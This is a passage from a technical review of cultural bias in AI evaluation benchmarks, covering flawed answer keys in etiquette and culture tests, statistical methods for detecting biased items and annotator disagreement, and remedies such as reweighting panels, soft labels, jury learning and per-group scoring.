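So nearly half the time, "spoon" would not get enough votes. If "chopsticks" did, the answer key would mark "spoon" as false, and a model that correctly accepted both would lose the point. Only 142 of the 1,696 questions have more than one correct option, and requiring only three votes out of five would probably have produced more. The strict rule protects against careless checkers, but it also marks some common practices as wrong.

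Scores for different regions are also hard to compare, because people in each region wrote their own questions. Food was the subject of 39% of the Italian questions, and religion of 24% of the Israeli ones. The models averaged 57.9% on North America and 37.8% on the Middle East. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little about the regions with low scores, but the writers in those regions could also have chosen harder topics. Comparing models on the same region avoids this problem. Mistral Large, from a French developer, scored 44.6% on Western Europe, while GPT-4o scored 56.2%, so a model from a local developer does not necessarily know more about the region.

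### One label for two questions

NormAd-ETI tests whether models can judge etiquette in 75 countries. Each of its 2,615 short stories describes someone's behaviour, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "neither" to whether the behaviour is acceptable. Along with the story, the model sees either a specific rule of etiquette, a country and a general value, or just a country. Accuracy falls as this information becomes vaguer, possibly because models don't know the countries' customs.

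In a November 2026 audit, *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues show that much of the fall has another cause. Each of the 797 neutral items in NormAd-ETI pairs a story with a rule from a different group of cultures. The correct answer is "neither" because the rule has no bearing on the story. The instructions don't explain this, so one answer has to cover both whether the rule applies and whether the behaviour follows it.

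In one neutral item, a guest greets the host and thanks her before leaving. The paired rule is about dressing neatly and avoiding old clothes. A model given the rule can work out that it is irrelevant. In the country-only version, the model gets the story, which was originally written for Austria, and the word "Peru". "Yes" would be a sensible answer, but the benchmark marks it wrong because of a clothing rule that the model wasn't given.

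Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash shows what this does to the score.

| Correct answer | Items | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy with only the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 943 | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| No | 875 | 96.9% | 91.4% |
| Neither | 797 | 84.1% | 0% |
| All | 2,615 | 92.8% | 65.3% |

The model's accuracy fell by 27.5 points, and 25.6 of those came from the neutral items. On the stories to which a rule did apply, it was still right 94% of the time with nothing but the country's name. Since 69.5% of the items are of that kind, the total is:

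accuracy = 0.695 × accuracy on "yes" and "no" items + 0.305 × accuracy on neutral items

A model that identified every neutral item but guessed at random between "yes" and "no" on the rest would also score 65%. A company choosing a chatbot for travellers would want to know which of these two models it had, but it couldn't tell from the score alone.

The auditors tried to separate the two questions by asking them one at a time. They scored each with Youden's J, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. When seven models had only the country, without the rule, their average score fell from 0.63 to 0.05 on whether a rule applies, and from 0.88 to 0.53 on whether the behaviour was acceptable. So models lose some accuracy on etiquette itself, but they lose nearly all ability to recognise neutral items.

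Asking the questions separately worked for the two strongest models. The five small ones still mixed them up. When shown the rule, they were on average 38 percentage points more likely to call the rule irrelevant when the behaviour broke it than when the behaviour followed it. Defining "neither" in the original question helped the models find neutral items when they could see the rule, but it helped much less when they were given only the country, and it made them worse at the "yes" and "no" items. Singh, Pathak and colleagues recommend reporting the two results separately. They didn't test people on the country-only version, so it's unclear how well a well-travelled person would do.

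### Whether this is only trivia

Better labels wouldn't satisfy critics who think such tests measure the wrong thing. Oh and colleagues object to a "trivia-centered paradigm" that reduces culture to isolated facts. One of their examples is Korean, where verb forms depend on the relationship between the speakers. A chatbot's casual "Good question!" may be grammatically correct and still sound rude. They quote a Korean user who felt a bit offended when ChatGPT suddenly switched to informal speech. A model could answer every multiple-choice question about Korean politeness correctly and still make this mistake in conversation.

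*Culture is Not Trivia* adds that culture changes as people interact, while a benchmark's answers stay fixed. It also argues that systems which collect cultural facts from online discussion mostly learn stereotypes. For example, "Midwesterners call fizzy drinks 'pop'" describes how some Americans speak, but it is also a belief about Midwesterners, and the belief appears in text about the group whether or not a particular member fits it. CulturalBench gives this concern some support, even though people wrote its questions from experience. A program that ignored the question and picked the option most closely associated with the country's name got 40% of the ordinary version right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

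Oh and colleagues call knowledge of cultural facts important, and *Culture is Not Trivia* describes work that uses such facts as proxies for culture as an important step towards fairer technology. Ignorance of basic facts can do harm. A chatbot that gives Brazil's emergency number to someone with chest pain in Japan could delay help. A visitor to Singapore may take somebody's seat if their chatbot doesn't recognise that a packet of tissues reserves it.

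The objection is therefore strongest against treating a high score as cultural competence. A low score on well-made questions is good evidence that a model will fail people who rely on it for that knowledge. But a high score doesn't show that a chatbot speaks to Koreans politely, just as passing a theory test doesn't show that a person can drive. To find that out, researchers have to let Koreans talk to it.

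## Statistical methods for finding culturally biased items

Singh, Romanou and colleagues found the cultural questions in MMLU by having people read and tag them, which can reveal only what the readers notice. Four statistical methods can help find culturally biased items by looking for unusual patterns in the answers instead. Each looks for a different pattern and can miss bias that another would find.

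### Comparing people with equal total scores

If people in country A get an exam question right more often than people in country B, the question may be biased, or people in A may know more about the subject. Test makers try to separate these explanations by comparing people who know about the same amount, usually using total exam score as a proxy for knowledge. Educational Testing Service's *A DIF Primer* (2003) defines *differential item functioning* as a difference between groups in how people of roughly equal knowledge and skill do on a question. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes this from "impact", the difference between groups before matching.

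Analysts usually look for biased items with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which combines several two-by-two tables. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) discusses its use on test questions. Suppose 100 people from each of two countries take an economics exam, and one question mentions a "Mom & Pop" business. The analyst groups everyone by total score, then counts each country's right and wrong answers to that question within each group.

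| Total score | A: right | A: wrong | B: right | B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 24 | 12 | 48 |
| High | 48 | 12 | 24 | 16 |

The procedure combines the score bands into one odds ratio, where n is the number of people in a band (here 100 in each):

odds ratio = sum of (A right × B wrong ÷ n) ÷ sum of (A wrong × B right ÷ n)

= (7.68 + 7.68) ÷ (2.88 + 2.88) = 2.67

A ratio of 1 would mean that the question was equally hard for people from both groups with similar scores. Here the odds of a right answer are 2.67 times as high for people from A. Without matching people by score, the ratio would be 3.16, so A's larger number of high scorers explains only a little of the gap.

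ETS sorts questions into three classes by the size of this effect. *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, a page by the measurement software maker Winsteps, gives the limits for the ratio's natural logarithm, which is 0.98 in this example. A question is in class C, "moderate to large", if the logarithm is at least 0.64 and significantly above 0.43. It is in class B, "slight to moderate", if the logarithm is at least 0.43 and significantly different from zero. All other questions are in class A. With only 200 people, the estimate is too uncertain for class C, so the "Mom & Pop" question is in class B. With 400 people and the same percentages, it would be in class C.

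Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls a result like this necessary but not sufficient for bias. Somebody still has to judge whether what makes the question harder for one group is part of the subject being tested. An economics question that depends on knowing the expression "Mom & Pop" is biased, because knowing that expression isn't part of economics. A question about the Reformation might also favour people from one country, but it could still belong in a history exam.

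The method can also work on judgements, with the number of posts an annotator calls offensive as the total score. Comparing equally strict annotators from two countries one post at a time can reveal differences that a regression on average strictness misses, such as annotators in one country objecting to religious jokes and those in the other to swearing. But the annotators would need to have labelled many of the same posts, and each of CREHate's annotators labelled too few.

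This method cannot detect bias that runs through the whole exam, because such bias also lowers the total score used for matching. Suppose the exam is in English, and difficulty reading it lowers the score of everyone in B by ten marks, spread evenly over the questions. Someone from B who knows as much as a person from A with 70 marks then scores 60. The analyst compares them with people from A who scored 60 but know less, so no question stands out. If 90 of the 100 questions were equally biased against B, the other ten would appear to be biased against A. Test makers can refine the matching score by removing flagged questions and repeating the analysis, a practice *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) discusses. That helps when few questions are biased, but in the exam with 90 biased questions it would remove the ten fair ones.

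### Measuring how readily raters call something hateful

Rasch measurement, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, uses a statistical model to put comments, questions and raters on a single scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to a collection of 50,070 comments that 11,143 people had rated. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, from whether its tone was negative to whether it called for genocide. The model describes the odds that a rater chooses one answer rather than the next milder one:

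log odds = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the question is, and τ is the size of the step between the two answers. The researchers call α the rater's severity, but "tolerance" is a clearer name because raters with a higher α are less likely to call a comment hateful. For a comment with θ = 1.5, a question with δ = 0.5 and a step of zero, a rater with a tolerance of −0.5 has log odds of 1.5, or odds of about 4.5 to 1, while a rater with a tolerance of +0.5 has odds of about 1.6 to 1.

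Sachdeva and Boudol used human ratings to set fixed values for the comments and questions, then estimated the tolerance of nine AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All nine were less tolerant than the median human rater. In a wider set of 33 models, generally more capable models tended to be more tolerant (correlation 0.52).

The researchers then added terms to detect questions on which a model was more or less tolerant than usual, much as differential item functioning detects items on which a group's score differs from its usual level. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 showed a significant difference. All nine models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, but they were generally less likely to call it dehumanising, violent or genocidal. These differences partly cancel out in an average across questions.

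How readily the models flagged a comment also depended on whom it targeted, and differed significantly from what was expected in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Agreement between the models would not have revealed such problems. For example, the models agreed well on the question about violence, even though the steps between its five possible answers came out in the wrong order.

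The groups in this study are the targets of the comments, not the raters' cultures, and the comments are mostly in English. Researchers could look for cultural bias in the labels by adding a term to the model for each combination of comment and rater's country. A prejudice shared by all the human raters would still go undetected, because it would become part of θ, the comment's hatefulness score.

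### Working out a group's answers from its agreement

An anthropologist studying an unfamiliar community often has to find out both what the accepted answers are and who knows them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from how often people agree. Their method, *cultural consensus theory*, assumes that people who know a shared answer will give it, while people who don't will guess.

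Let Dᵢ be person i's *competence*, the share of questions to which they know the group's answer. If each question has L possible answers, two people give the same answer when both know it, or otherwise with a chance of one in L:

P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) ÷ L

The analyst observes how often each pair matches, and solves for the product of their competences:

DᵢDⱼ = (L × share of matches − 1) ÷ (L − 1)

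One pair gives a single equation with two unknowns, but three people give three equations with three unknowns. Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Call three of the students X, Y and Z. X and Y gave the same answer 27 times, X and Z 25 times, and Y and Z 34 times. The formula turns these counts into products of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70, so:

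D(X)² = 0.35 × 0.25 ÷ 0.70 = 0.125

That makes X's competence 0.35, which in turn makes Y's 0.99 and Z's 0.71. Their scores on the real answer key, corrected for guessing, were 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80. Three students are enough to identify the weakest but give only rough values. With all 41 students, competence estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with competence measured by the key.

The last step finds the most probable answer to each question, giving more weight to competent people's answers. This recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers without using the answer key. The exception was the false statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most of the students believed. A group's consensus is therefore good evidence of what the group believes, but that belief can be wrong.

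The method assumes that everybody shares one set of right answers, that they answer independently, and that each person's competence is the same on every question. Romney and colleagues check these assumptions with factor analysis, which looks for the fewest underlying patterns that can explain who agrees with whom. Each pattern has an *eigenvalue*, which measures how much agreement it accounts for. If there is a single consensus, everyone's competence is positive and the first eigenvalue is several times the second. For the 41 students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes a test that doesn't rely on this ratio.

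A benchmark's makers could run the analysis separately for each country and compare the inferred answers with the reference labels. They could also run it on all the annotators together, in which case a large second eigenvalue would be a sign that one labelling was mixing two standards.

But the method can treat a minority's disagreement as low competence. Suppose 90 people share one set of answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, and a minority of ten share a set that differs on 30% of the questions. Everyone's competence in their own group's answers is 0.8. If the analyst treats all 100 people as one culture, estimated competence is about 0.8 for the majority but 0.35 for the minority. Chance variation aside, the first eigenvalue is more than ten times the second, so the data pass the test for a single consensus. The method then gives the minority's answers less weight than a simple vote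 would.

### Consensus among language models

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied consensus theory to the World Values Survey. They had ten language models answer the survey for each of ten countries, using six versions of the prompt, and treated each of the resulting 60 sets of answers per country as a respondent. They compared the models' consensus with that of the real respondents on each subject. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The table shows three subjects, averaged over five countries with little ethnic diversity. "Strength of consensus" is the share of variation explained by the strongest pattern in the answers.

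| Subject | Questions on which models and people had the same consensus answer | Models' strength of consensus compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | 12 points higher |
| Science and technology | 48% | 15 points higher |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 31 points lower |

On corruption, the models mostly gave people's consensus answers but agreed with one another too strongly, which the researchers call "consensus inflation". On science and technology, they agreed strongly with one another but often not with people (a "heterogeneity gap"). On happiness, they had no clear consensus (a "consensus gap"). Accuracy against the majority's answers would show that the models did well on corruption, but not that they had lost much of the variety in people's opinions.

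Some of the models also had higher estimated competence than people on certain subjects. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that this means only that the models' answers were closer to the majority pattern, not that the models had greater knowledge of the culture.

The strength of the models' consensus is hard to interpret because consensus theory assumes independent respondents. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, and each model appears six times, so some of the extra agreement may come from counting nearly the same respondent repeatedly. Romney and colleagues also designed the theory for shared beliefs rather than personal preferences, so it suits some survey questions poorly. A question about how happy someone is, for example, has no answer that a whole country could know.

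### Items that only one group finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues developed a *cultural sensitivity score* for items that would look safe if a particular group of raters were missing. They divide countries into four quadrants according to whether their values are more traditional or secular, and whether people emphasize survival or self-expression more. A quadrant counts for an item only if at least three of its raters judged it. They also exclude quadrants whose raters were all of one gender, one age group or, where the data allow this check, one ethnicity.

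If k of a quadrant's n raters call an item unsafe, the score uses the probability H that most people in that quadrant would agree with them. Before seeing any votes, the method treats every level of support from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The score for quadrant q multiplies the probability that most people there find the item unsafe by the probabilities that most people in each other quadrant don't:

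S = H(q) × (1 − H) for each other quadrant

The researchers flag an item when S is above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant. In one example, a comment calls something about the Catholic Church disgusting. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. H is 98.4% for the first quadrant and 0.2% for the second, so S is 0.98.

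In the six datasets that allowed the comparison, the method flagged about 10% of items on average, including 485 of 4,453 in Davani and colleagues' data and 174 of 1,562 in CREHate. A benchmark that left out the relevant quadrant would label these items safe. The 10% is a share of all items examined, although the paper's conclusion describes it as a share of unsafe items.

How much of that 10% reflects culture is uncertain. The share fell to 3.4% when the researchers required S to be above 0.7 instead of 0.5, and to 0.4% when they required it to be above 0.9. Small panels can also differ by chance. If five people from each of two quadrants vote on a post, the method will flag it about 30% of the time when exactly half the people in each quadrant find it unsafe, and 9% of the time when a fifth do. Assigning raters to quadrants at random and repeating the calculation would show how many flags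 to expect from chance, as Lee and colleagues' mixed groups did for disagreement between countries.

The score also misses any item that two quadrants consider unsafe and two consider safe, however much they disagree. It can hide the views of a minority within a quadrant, or even of a whole country, because a quadrant may combine countries with quite different values.

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could pick out items that need more raters. After training on items from Davani and colleagues' data, a small model, Gemma 3 4B, distinguished sensitive items from those that every quadrant found safe with an F1 score of 0.72. Calling every item sensitive would have scored 0.67, and the training didn't transfer to the other datasets, so the method is not yet much help.

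### Telling ambiguity from a difference of view

Annotators may split on the mother-in-law joke because it is unclear or because they disagree about manners, and the vote alone doesn't show which. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates four sources of variation that can produce such a split.

| Source | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The item | βⱼ | The joke is so unclear that anyone would struggle to judge it |
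| The annotator | ρᵢ | One annotator often misses sarcasm |
| The occasion | σᵢⱼₜ | An annotator is tired that day |
| The relation between annotator and item | δᵢⱼ | An annotator has a settled view of this joke that others don't share |

To tell these apart, researchers need annotators to judge the same items more than once. Suppose the five annotators see the joke again two months later, along with everyone's labels and reasons but not their names. If people on both sides still accept their own earlier label, they have different views. If many reject their earlier label, the joke was probably ambiguous or they had labelled it carelessly.

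Chew and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had written down their reasons. Two months later they judged all the labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted labels that differed from the consensus as errors, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error of other items. When they instead counted labels that the annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items. People who disagreed about an ambiguous item therefore tended to stand by their own reading of it. The first result is less surprising because the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the pattern of labels.

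They also estimated what affects whether a judge accepts another annotator's label:

log odds of acceptance = average + labeller + judge + item + labeller–judge pair

The variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labellers. A large variance for pairs means certain people consistently accept each other's answers, even after allowing for how demanding each judge is and how hard the items are. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths fit the task better than a single shared truth.

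That conclusion is stronger than these figures support. According to the researchers' own guide, if truths are individual, the variances for labellers and pairs should be much larger than the variance for items, but here the item variance is four times the pair variance. The 16 pairs include four in which people judged their own labels, so part of the pair effect may come from people preferring their own reasons. Chew and colleagues also caution that a pair effect doesn't prove there are several valid truths, since two people may agree because they had the same training or use the same faulty shortcut.

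The study had only four annotators and no data on culture. Researchers could extend it by recruiting many people from each country and checking whether they accept labels from their own country more often than labels from elsewhere.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Question it answers | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential item functioning, including Rasch models | Many answers from each person, and everyone's group | Is this item unusually hard, or unusually offensive, for one group? | Bias shared by all the items |
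| Cultural consensus theory | The same questions answered by the same people | Does this group share one set of answers, and what are they? | Treats dissent as low competence |
| Cultural sensitivity score | At least three votes per item from each of two or more groups | Would leaving out one group make this item look safe? | Chance splits in small panels, and minorities within a group |
| Decomposition of disagreement | Repeated judgements of the same items, ideally with reasons | Is the item unclear, or do people hold different views of it? | Why people agree |

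Consensus theory and the decomposition can reveal groups of people who answer alike without data on anyone's country, even if the groups turn out to differ by age or religion instead of nationality. Differential item functioning and the sensitivity score can compare only groups that somebody has recorded.

Most existing benchmarks don't have the data needed for all four methods. Typically, a few annotators label each post and different annotators label the next one. If the makers recorded where the annotators lived, they can calculate the sensitivity score, but too few people have judged the same posts for the other methods to work well.

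More of these methods would be possible, without costing more, if 100 people from each of two countries all labelled the same 100 posts. They would produce 20,000 labels, about half as many as CREHate has. Researchers could use those labels to look for differential item functioning, test for a consensus in each country and calculate the sensitivity score with countries in place of quadrants. If the same people returned two months later to judge a sample of the labels and reasons, researchers could also find out which disputed posts were merely unclear.

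## Correcting the labels and the scores

A benchmark's makers can respond to cultural bias by recruiting different annotators, keeping more than one label per item, or changing how they score models. Developers can also let a model answer different users differently. These remedies address different faults, so a team with a balanced group of annotators may still publish a biased score.

### Balancing the panel

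The most direct remedy is a *crossed* panel, in which people from every culture label every item. Four of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed have one, including CREHate. The researchers recommend balancing annotators by culture, age, gender and ethnicity at once, which none of the eight datasets did. They also advise recording where annotators were born or have lived longest, because someone who moved recently may not share the outlook of their new country, and people with two nationalities may report whichever one gets them better-paid work.

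Somebody still has to decide what a balanced panel is. Equal numbers from Singapore and India would give each Singaporean far more influence than each Indian, but if numbers were proportional to population, the Indian panelists would win almost every vote. A company could instead match the panel to its users, which would give little say to countries where few people use the product yet.

A balanced panel can change a majority label, as it did for the post that groups A and B judged differently. But if the makers keep only the new label, they only change which group's judgement is discarded. Fleisig and colleagues add that annotation projects often don't limit how many items one person may label, so a few very active people can dominate even a varied pool.

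### Reweighting an unbalanced panel

If it's too late to recruit more people, the team can give some votes more weight:

weight = share the group should have ÷ share it has in the panel

Suppose a panel has 90 people from country A and 10 from country B, and the company wants the two countries to count equally. Each vote from A gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and each vote from B gets 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. If 72 of the 90 people from A and one of the 10 from B call a post fine, the share calling it fine is 73% without weighting and 45% with it, so weighting changes the label from "fine" to "offensive".

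Half of that result now depends on ten people. If two more of them had called the post fine, the weighted share would have been 55% and the label would have stayed the same. Survey researchers measure this loss of precision with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 36, so the 100 weighted votes are roughly as informative as 36 unweighted ones. Weighting also can't make up for missing people, and most panels of five drawn from this pool would include nobody from country B. If the ten people from B are all students, weighting makes students' opinions count for the whole country.

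### Spending human effort where AI does worst

Many researchers now have an AI model label everything and then correct its mistakes with a smaller number of human labels. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, adapt this approach to groups that disagree. Their method, Perspective-Driven Inference, estimates each group's average rating instead of one correct answer. It works on pairs, each made up of a text and a person with known traits who could rate it:

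1. An AI model rates the text in every pair.
2. The researchers collect human ratings for a few pairs chosen at random.
3. A second program learns from these how large the AI model's error tends to be for people with particular traits.
4. The researchers collect the next batch of human ratings mostly from people for whom the program predicts large errors, then retrain the program and repeat until the budget runs out.
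5. They use the human ratings to correct the AI model's average for each group.

The correction has to allow for having asked some people more often than others. If π is the probability of collecting the human rating for a pair, its simplest form is:

group average = average of [AI rating + (human rating − AI rating) ÷ π]

The second term is zero for pairs without a human rating. Suppose a group has ten pairs and the AI model rates every text 2. The researchers collect human ratings for two of the pairs, each selected with probability 0.2, and get a 3 and a 2. The first is 1 higher than the model's rating, so it adds 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. The second matches the model's rating, so it adds nothing. Dividing 5 by the ten pairs gives a correction of 0.5, which raises the estimated average from 2 to 2.5.

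Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with 1,000 annotations for each and a budget of 200 human ratings. They grouped people by age, gender and education, not by culture. GPT-5.2 was least accurate for people aged 50 and over. The table shows each method's average error over 20 trials, in percentage points.

| Method | Politeness: mean of three age groups | Politeness: 50 and over | Offensiveness: mean of three age groups | Offensiveness: 50 and over |
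|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone, shown a few examples | 7.5 | 16.3 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.2 plus human ratings chosen at random | 6.4 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Perspective-Driven Inference | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Human ratings helped a great deal on offensiveness, but choosing whom to ask helped much less. Compared with random choice, Perspective-Driven Inference reduced the error for the oldest group by 0.4 points and raised it for people under 35 from 2.4 to 7.3. On politeness, GPT-5.2 alone, with no examples, came almost as close for the oldest group (11.5). Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't consistently beat random choice overall, and recommend it for groups that AI models represent badly.

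The method doesn't automatically favour minorities either. On offensiveness, it collected fewer ratings from Black annotators than random choice did (6.8 against 9.0 on average), because it allocates ratings by predicted error, not group size. It can't distinguish a group that an AI model misjudges from one whose members disagree with each other, so it may direct ratings to a divided group that the model already represents well. In simulations, it beat random choice only when the budget covered at least a fifth of the items. It also requires more work from groups that AI serves badly, who are often already marginalised, and the researchers say that these annotators' pay should reflect this. Fleisig and colleagues call such work an undue burden if those groups don't get a better service in return.

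### AI models as stand-ins for people

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI models can replace missing annotators. In one, Saakyan and colleagues had four models predict whether most people in each of their four cultural quadrants would find an item unsafe. They trained two of the models on such judgements and only prompted the other two, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash. On CREHate and a set of chatbot conversations, the models beat a program that called everything unsafe. On Davani and colleagues' comments, the only collection with labels from all four quadrants, the models didn't consistently beat that program. For two of the quadrants, every model was about as inaccurate as the program or worse.

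The researchers conclude that AI models shouldn't replace raters from different cultures but can help choose which items need more human labels. Their best model chose items only slightly better than flagging everything. Still, errors are less harmful in that role, because a needless flag only adds a few extra labels, while a wrong prediction used as a label is recorded in the benchmark as a culture's opinion.

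Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, defend using AI models for a different task, estimating what share of a group would call a comment toxic. They took 120 comments that at least 50 American crowdworkers from each gender group had judged, and asked models, for example, what percentage of women would find each comment toxic. A single answer from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

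An AI model can match the average of a few labels without being very accurate. If 60% of women would call a comment toxic, one woman's label is either 0 or 1, so as an estimate of that 60% it has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Averaging k labels divides this error by k. A model that was always 24 percentage points off would have a squared error of about 0.06, which is as good as averaging four labels. To match 50 labels, it would have to be within about 7 points.

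Amin and colleagues also found that, on a dataset of chatbot conversations, the error of the model they tested grew as groups became more specific and was generally larger for less common groups. Turning on a model's reasoning mode could make its estimates worse, apparently because it applied a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say. People predicted differences between men's and non-binary people's judgements better than most of the models did. The researchers warn against assuming that their result holds for cultural values without testing it.

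The two findings are compatible. Amin and colleagues measured how far a model's estimate was from the actual percentage, while Saakyan and colleagues measured whether a model got the majority's answer right. If 45% of a group would call a comment toxic and a model estimates 55%, the estimate is only ten points off but gets the majority wrong. The studies also looked at different groups. Amin and colleagues studied gender groups in the United States, which are large and appear in a lot of English text, and they expect models to do worse on groups that don't.

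Mehrotra and colleagues' results help explain when AI estimates are useful. The researchers averaged ratings over many texts, which cancels out much of the random variation between people but doesn't remove an error that a model repeats on every text. An AI model can therefore be a reasonable substitute for three people's views of one post, but a poor one for 200 ratings across a benchmark. To settle when AI estimates are useful for culture, researchers would need to ask current models what percentage of Singaporeans would call each CREHate post hateful, and compare the answers with labels from about 50 Singaporeans per post.

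### Keeping the whole distribution

Instead of choosing one label, a benchmark can keep a soft label such as 59% "fine" and 41% "offensive". A model then predicts the percentages, and researchers often score it by *cross-entropy*:

H(p, q) = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k, and qₖ is the share that the model predicts. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a model that predicts 59% "fine" scores 0.68, one that predicts 90% scores 1.01, and one that predicts 99% scores 1.89. A model that is certain the post is fine gets an infinite score.

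To see why the best prediction is the whole distribution, let p be the true share for "fine" and q the predicted share. As q changes, the cost changes at the rate

−p ÷ q + (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)

This is zero only when q equals p. As q increases, the loss falls until q reaches p and then rises. If answers are scored by accuracy, the best strategy is always to answer "fine".

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, nevertheless dropped cross-entropy from their competition on learning from disagreement, because earlier work had found that it behaves counterintuitively. For example, a perfect prediction scores 0 on a unanimous post but 0.68 on this post. The replacements include the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares and is zero for any perfect prediction. One weakness of this measure is that if only one person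 labels each post, a model gets the lowest expected distance by being certain of the more common answer, just as under accuracy, whereas expected cross-entropy is still lowest at 59%.

Soft labels need many annotators. If 59% of people would call a post fine, the share who say so in a panel of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points. A soft label also reproduces any imbalance in the annotator pool, and it doesn't identify who disagrees. Gordon, Patel and colleagues point out in *Jury Learning* (2022) that a designer usually needs to know who objects and why, not only how many. A figure of 59% could mean that both groups are divided, or that most of group A approves and nearly everyone in group B objects.

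Later tests of soft labels have had mixed results. In 2025, *Perspectives in Play* reported that training on them brought models closer to the distribution of people's answers and also improved classification. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing All Sides*, prompted four small language models to consider several points of view. Without examples in the prompt, asking for percentages worked best on a dataset of Arabic tweets about sexism and one of Italian irony, but asking for a single answer worked best on three English datasets. The datasets also differed in subject, and the Arabic and Italian ones had only three annotators per item, so these results don't show that Arabic or Italian speakers disagree in a special way.

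### Modelling annotators and choosing a jury

Another way to keep disagreement is to predict each annotator's answer. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a language model with one shared part that reads the text and a separate output for each annotator. They used 27,665 social media posts, each labelled for hate speech by about three of 18 people. The majority vote of the 18 predicted answers matched the real majority label better than a model trained only on majority labels (F1 score 59.5 against 57.3). Separate models for each annotator scored only 53.5, because some people had labelled too few posts to learn from. They also took 158 minutes to train, compared with 22 for the shared model.

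On a dataset of emotions with 82 annotators, the approach beat majority-label training on only two of six emotions, and on four once the researchers removed annotators who had given few labels, although the ranges of scores mostly overlapped. It was better at showing when a post was contentious. On the hate-speech data, its predicted answers varied much more on posts where it got the majority label wrong, so a website could send those posts to a human moderator.

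Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggested that an international platform could use such a model to respect local values without training a new one for each culture. They didn't test this, and 18 annotators are too few to represent the world's cultures. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports better results from grouping annotators who tend to agree and modelling each group, which also takes less computation than modelling every annotator separately. Grouping annotators this way can reveal a division that nobody recorded, but it may separate strict annotators from lenient ones instead of one culture from another.

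Jury learning lets the person using the model choose whose judgement counts. A moderator might ask for a jury of six women and six men, divided equally between four ethnic groups. The system picks annotators from the dataset who fit that description, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and combines the predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up to see how often the verdict changes. It can also find the smallest change to the make-up that would reverse a decision, or use a different jury for comments about religion.

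Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The share of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as large. Using these juries changed 14% of the decisions. Gordon and colleagues' system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined labels.

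The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better. The main advantage is that a moderator has to choose a jury openly, so other people can object to the choice. But the juries were chosen by moderators rather than by the affected communities, and a moderator could just as easily leave those communities out. The jurors' votes are also only predictions based on the original labels, so a moderator can't put Singaporeans on the jury if none of them labelled the data.

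### Scoring each group separately

Better labels make little difference if the final score doesn't use them. Fleisig and colleagues cite a finding that most research on preserving disagreement still tests models against majority or average labels. The simplest alternative is to publish a model's accuracy for each group. A company choosing between models can then compare their *lowest group accuracy*, which is each model's accuracy for the group whose labels it matches least often.

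Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, propose *cultural group parity*, which compares each group g with the group b that has the highest accuracy:

parity(g) = accuracy for g ÷ accuracy for b

A value near 1 means the model is about equally accurate for both. Because parity is a ratio, a developer can raise it by making a model worse. Suppose a model chooses between "fine" and "offensive" and matches country A's labels 90% of the time and country B's 72% of the time. The developer then replaces some of its answers with coin tosses.

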